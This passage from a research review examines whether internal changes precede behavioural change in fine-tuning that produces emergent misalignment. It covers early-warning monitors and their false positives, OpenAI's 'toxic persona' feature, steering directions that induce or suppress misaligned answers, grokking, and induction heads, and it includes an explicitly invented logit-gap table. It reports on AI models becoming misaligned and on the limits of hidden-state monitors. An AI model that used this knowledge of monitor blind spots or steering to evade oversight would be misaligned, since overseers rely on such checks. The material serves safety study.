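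The error rates suggest that the model's internals and its behavior mostly changed together, rather than the internals changing first. An alarm before the 6% mark counts as a false positive, and the reported false positive rate is 2.0% of 251 safe checkpoints, or about five. If that rate describes the same monitor, the monitor gave an early alarm in at most about five runs. Because the checkpoints are ten steps apart, they also can't show which change came first if both happened between two checkpoints.

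Movement along the directions was not specific to misalignment either. Two Llama runs had moved equally far along the main direction, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Only the full set of seven numbers distinguished them. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the movement reached its maximum within ten steps, so it no longer showed how far the misalignment had progressed.

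OpenAI's Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, provide a clearer case of an internal change without a visible one in behaviour. Using a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o, they found a feature that responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, and called it the "toxic persona" feature. They then fine-tuned copies on data with different proportions of bad examples:

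| Share of bad examples | "Toxic persona" feature | Measured misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | clearly more active | 0% |
| 25% | more active | mild for health advice, none for code |
| 75% | more active | present for both |

This comparison shows that an all-or-nothing score can stay at zero while something relevant in the hidden states has changed. It covers finished models rather than steps in a training run, so it doesn't show that the feature rises first during training. Adding the feature's direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it in misaligned models suppressed such answers, so the feature affects behaviour.

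The feature existed before the fine-tuning, and Nadaf's interventions also suggest that training uses something already in the model. Nadaf took the original Qwen model and extracted a small set of directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing them from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, and all of these results come from a single model. If this account is right, a model's behaviour can change strikingly because it uses an existing representation more strongly, without forming a new one.

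### Grokking and induction heads

Two older cases, both from training models from scratch, show how differently an inside and an outside can be timed.

Power and colleagues (2022) named the first of these changes grokking. They trained small networks on problems such as modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks soon got every training problem right but did no better than guessing on new ones. After much more training, their accuracy on new problems rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

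*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a small transformer solves such problems. The model represents numbers as rotations and adds them by combining the rotations. The researchers measured how well the model would do using only this part of its computation. This measure improved gradually while accuracy on new problems was still poor. Accuracy jumped later, when training had removed the memorised answers that interfered with the general method.

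The jump in accuracy is real, even though the progress behind it is gradual. Hong and Hong describe a theoretical analysis by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in which memorising and generalising are two competing stable solutions for a small network, and training switches it from one to the other. A mechanism can form slowly and still take over quickly, so a researcher who dated its formation by the jump in accuracy would put it much too late.

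Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and the model has just read "Mrs" again, the head finds the earlier "Mrs" and raises the logit of the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that these heads form within a short window early in training, and that models abruptly get better at using earlier text to predict later text in the same window.

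The team measured behaviour as a difference in loss, which is continuous, so the scoring method cannot explain why the change was abrupt. The heads formed at the same time as behaviour improved, which is only a correlation, but the team also changed the architecture in a way that made the heads easier to form, and the improvement in behaviour shifted with them. The causal evidence was strongest for small models made only of attention layers.

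In logged logit gaps, each of these patterns would look different. The following numbers are invented, and give the gap of the right token over its closest rival at six checkpoints:

| Pattern | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady change | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Grokking, new problem | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| – part from the general method | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
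| – part from memorised answers | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −2 | 0 |
| Induction head, repeated text | −3.0 | −2.9 | −2.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Induction head, text without repeats | −3.0 | −2.9 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −2.6 | −2.5 |
| One-checkpoint outlier | −3 | −3 | 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

If the change is steady, the gap crosses zero at the same speed as it moves before and after, so the flip doesn't mark an unusual change. In the grokking example, the total gap moves slowly and then leaps, but the part from the general method rises by 1 every time. Separating that part from the rest requires access to the model's internals and some knowledge of the mechanism. A log of total gaps would show the general method taking over but not its slow growth beforehand.

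When an induction head forms, the gap itself jumps, but only on text that contains a repeat. A researcher who logged the gap on text with and without repeats would learn what kind of ability had appeared, and could then check whether a head that attends to earlier repeats formed between checkpoints 3 and 4. The outlier produces two flips in a row, so comparing checkpoints 2 and 4 would show no change.

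All of this depends on saving checkpoints often enough. If only the first and last were saved, steady change, grokking and the induction head on repeated text would each show a single flip from a negative gap to a positive one. The spacing needed also varies. Betley and colleagues needed measurements every ten steps to see two groups of models diverge around step 40. The public Pythia checkpoints used by Arnold and colleagues are 1,000 steps apart, so a gap that jumps between two of them may have risen steadily in between.
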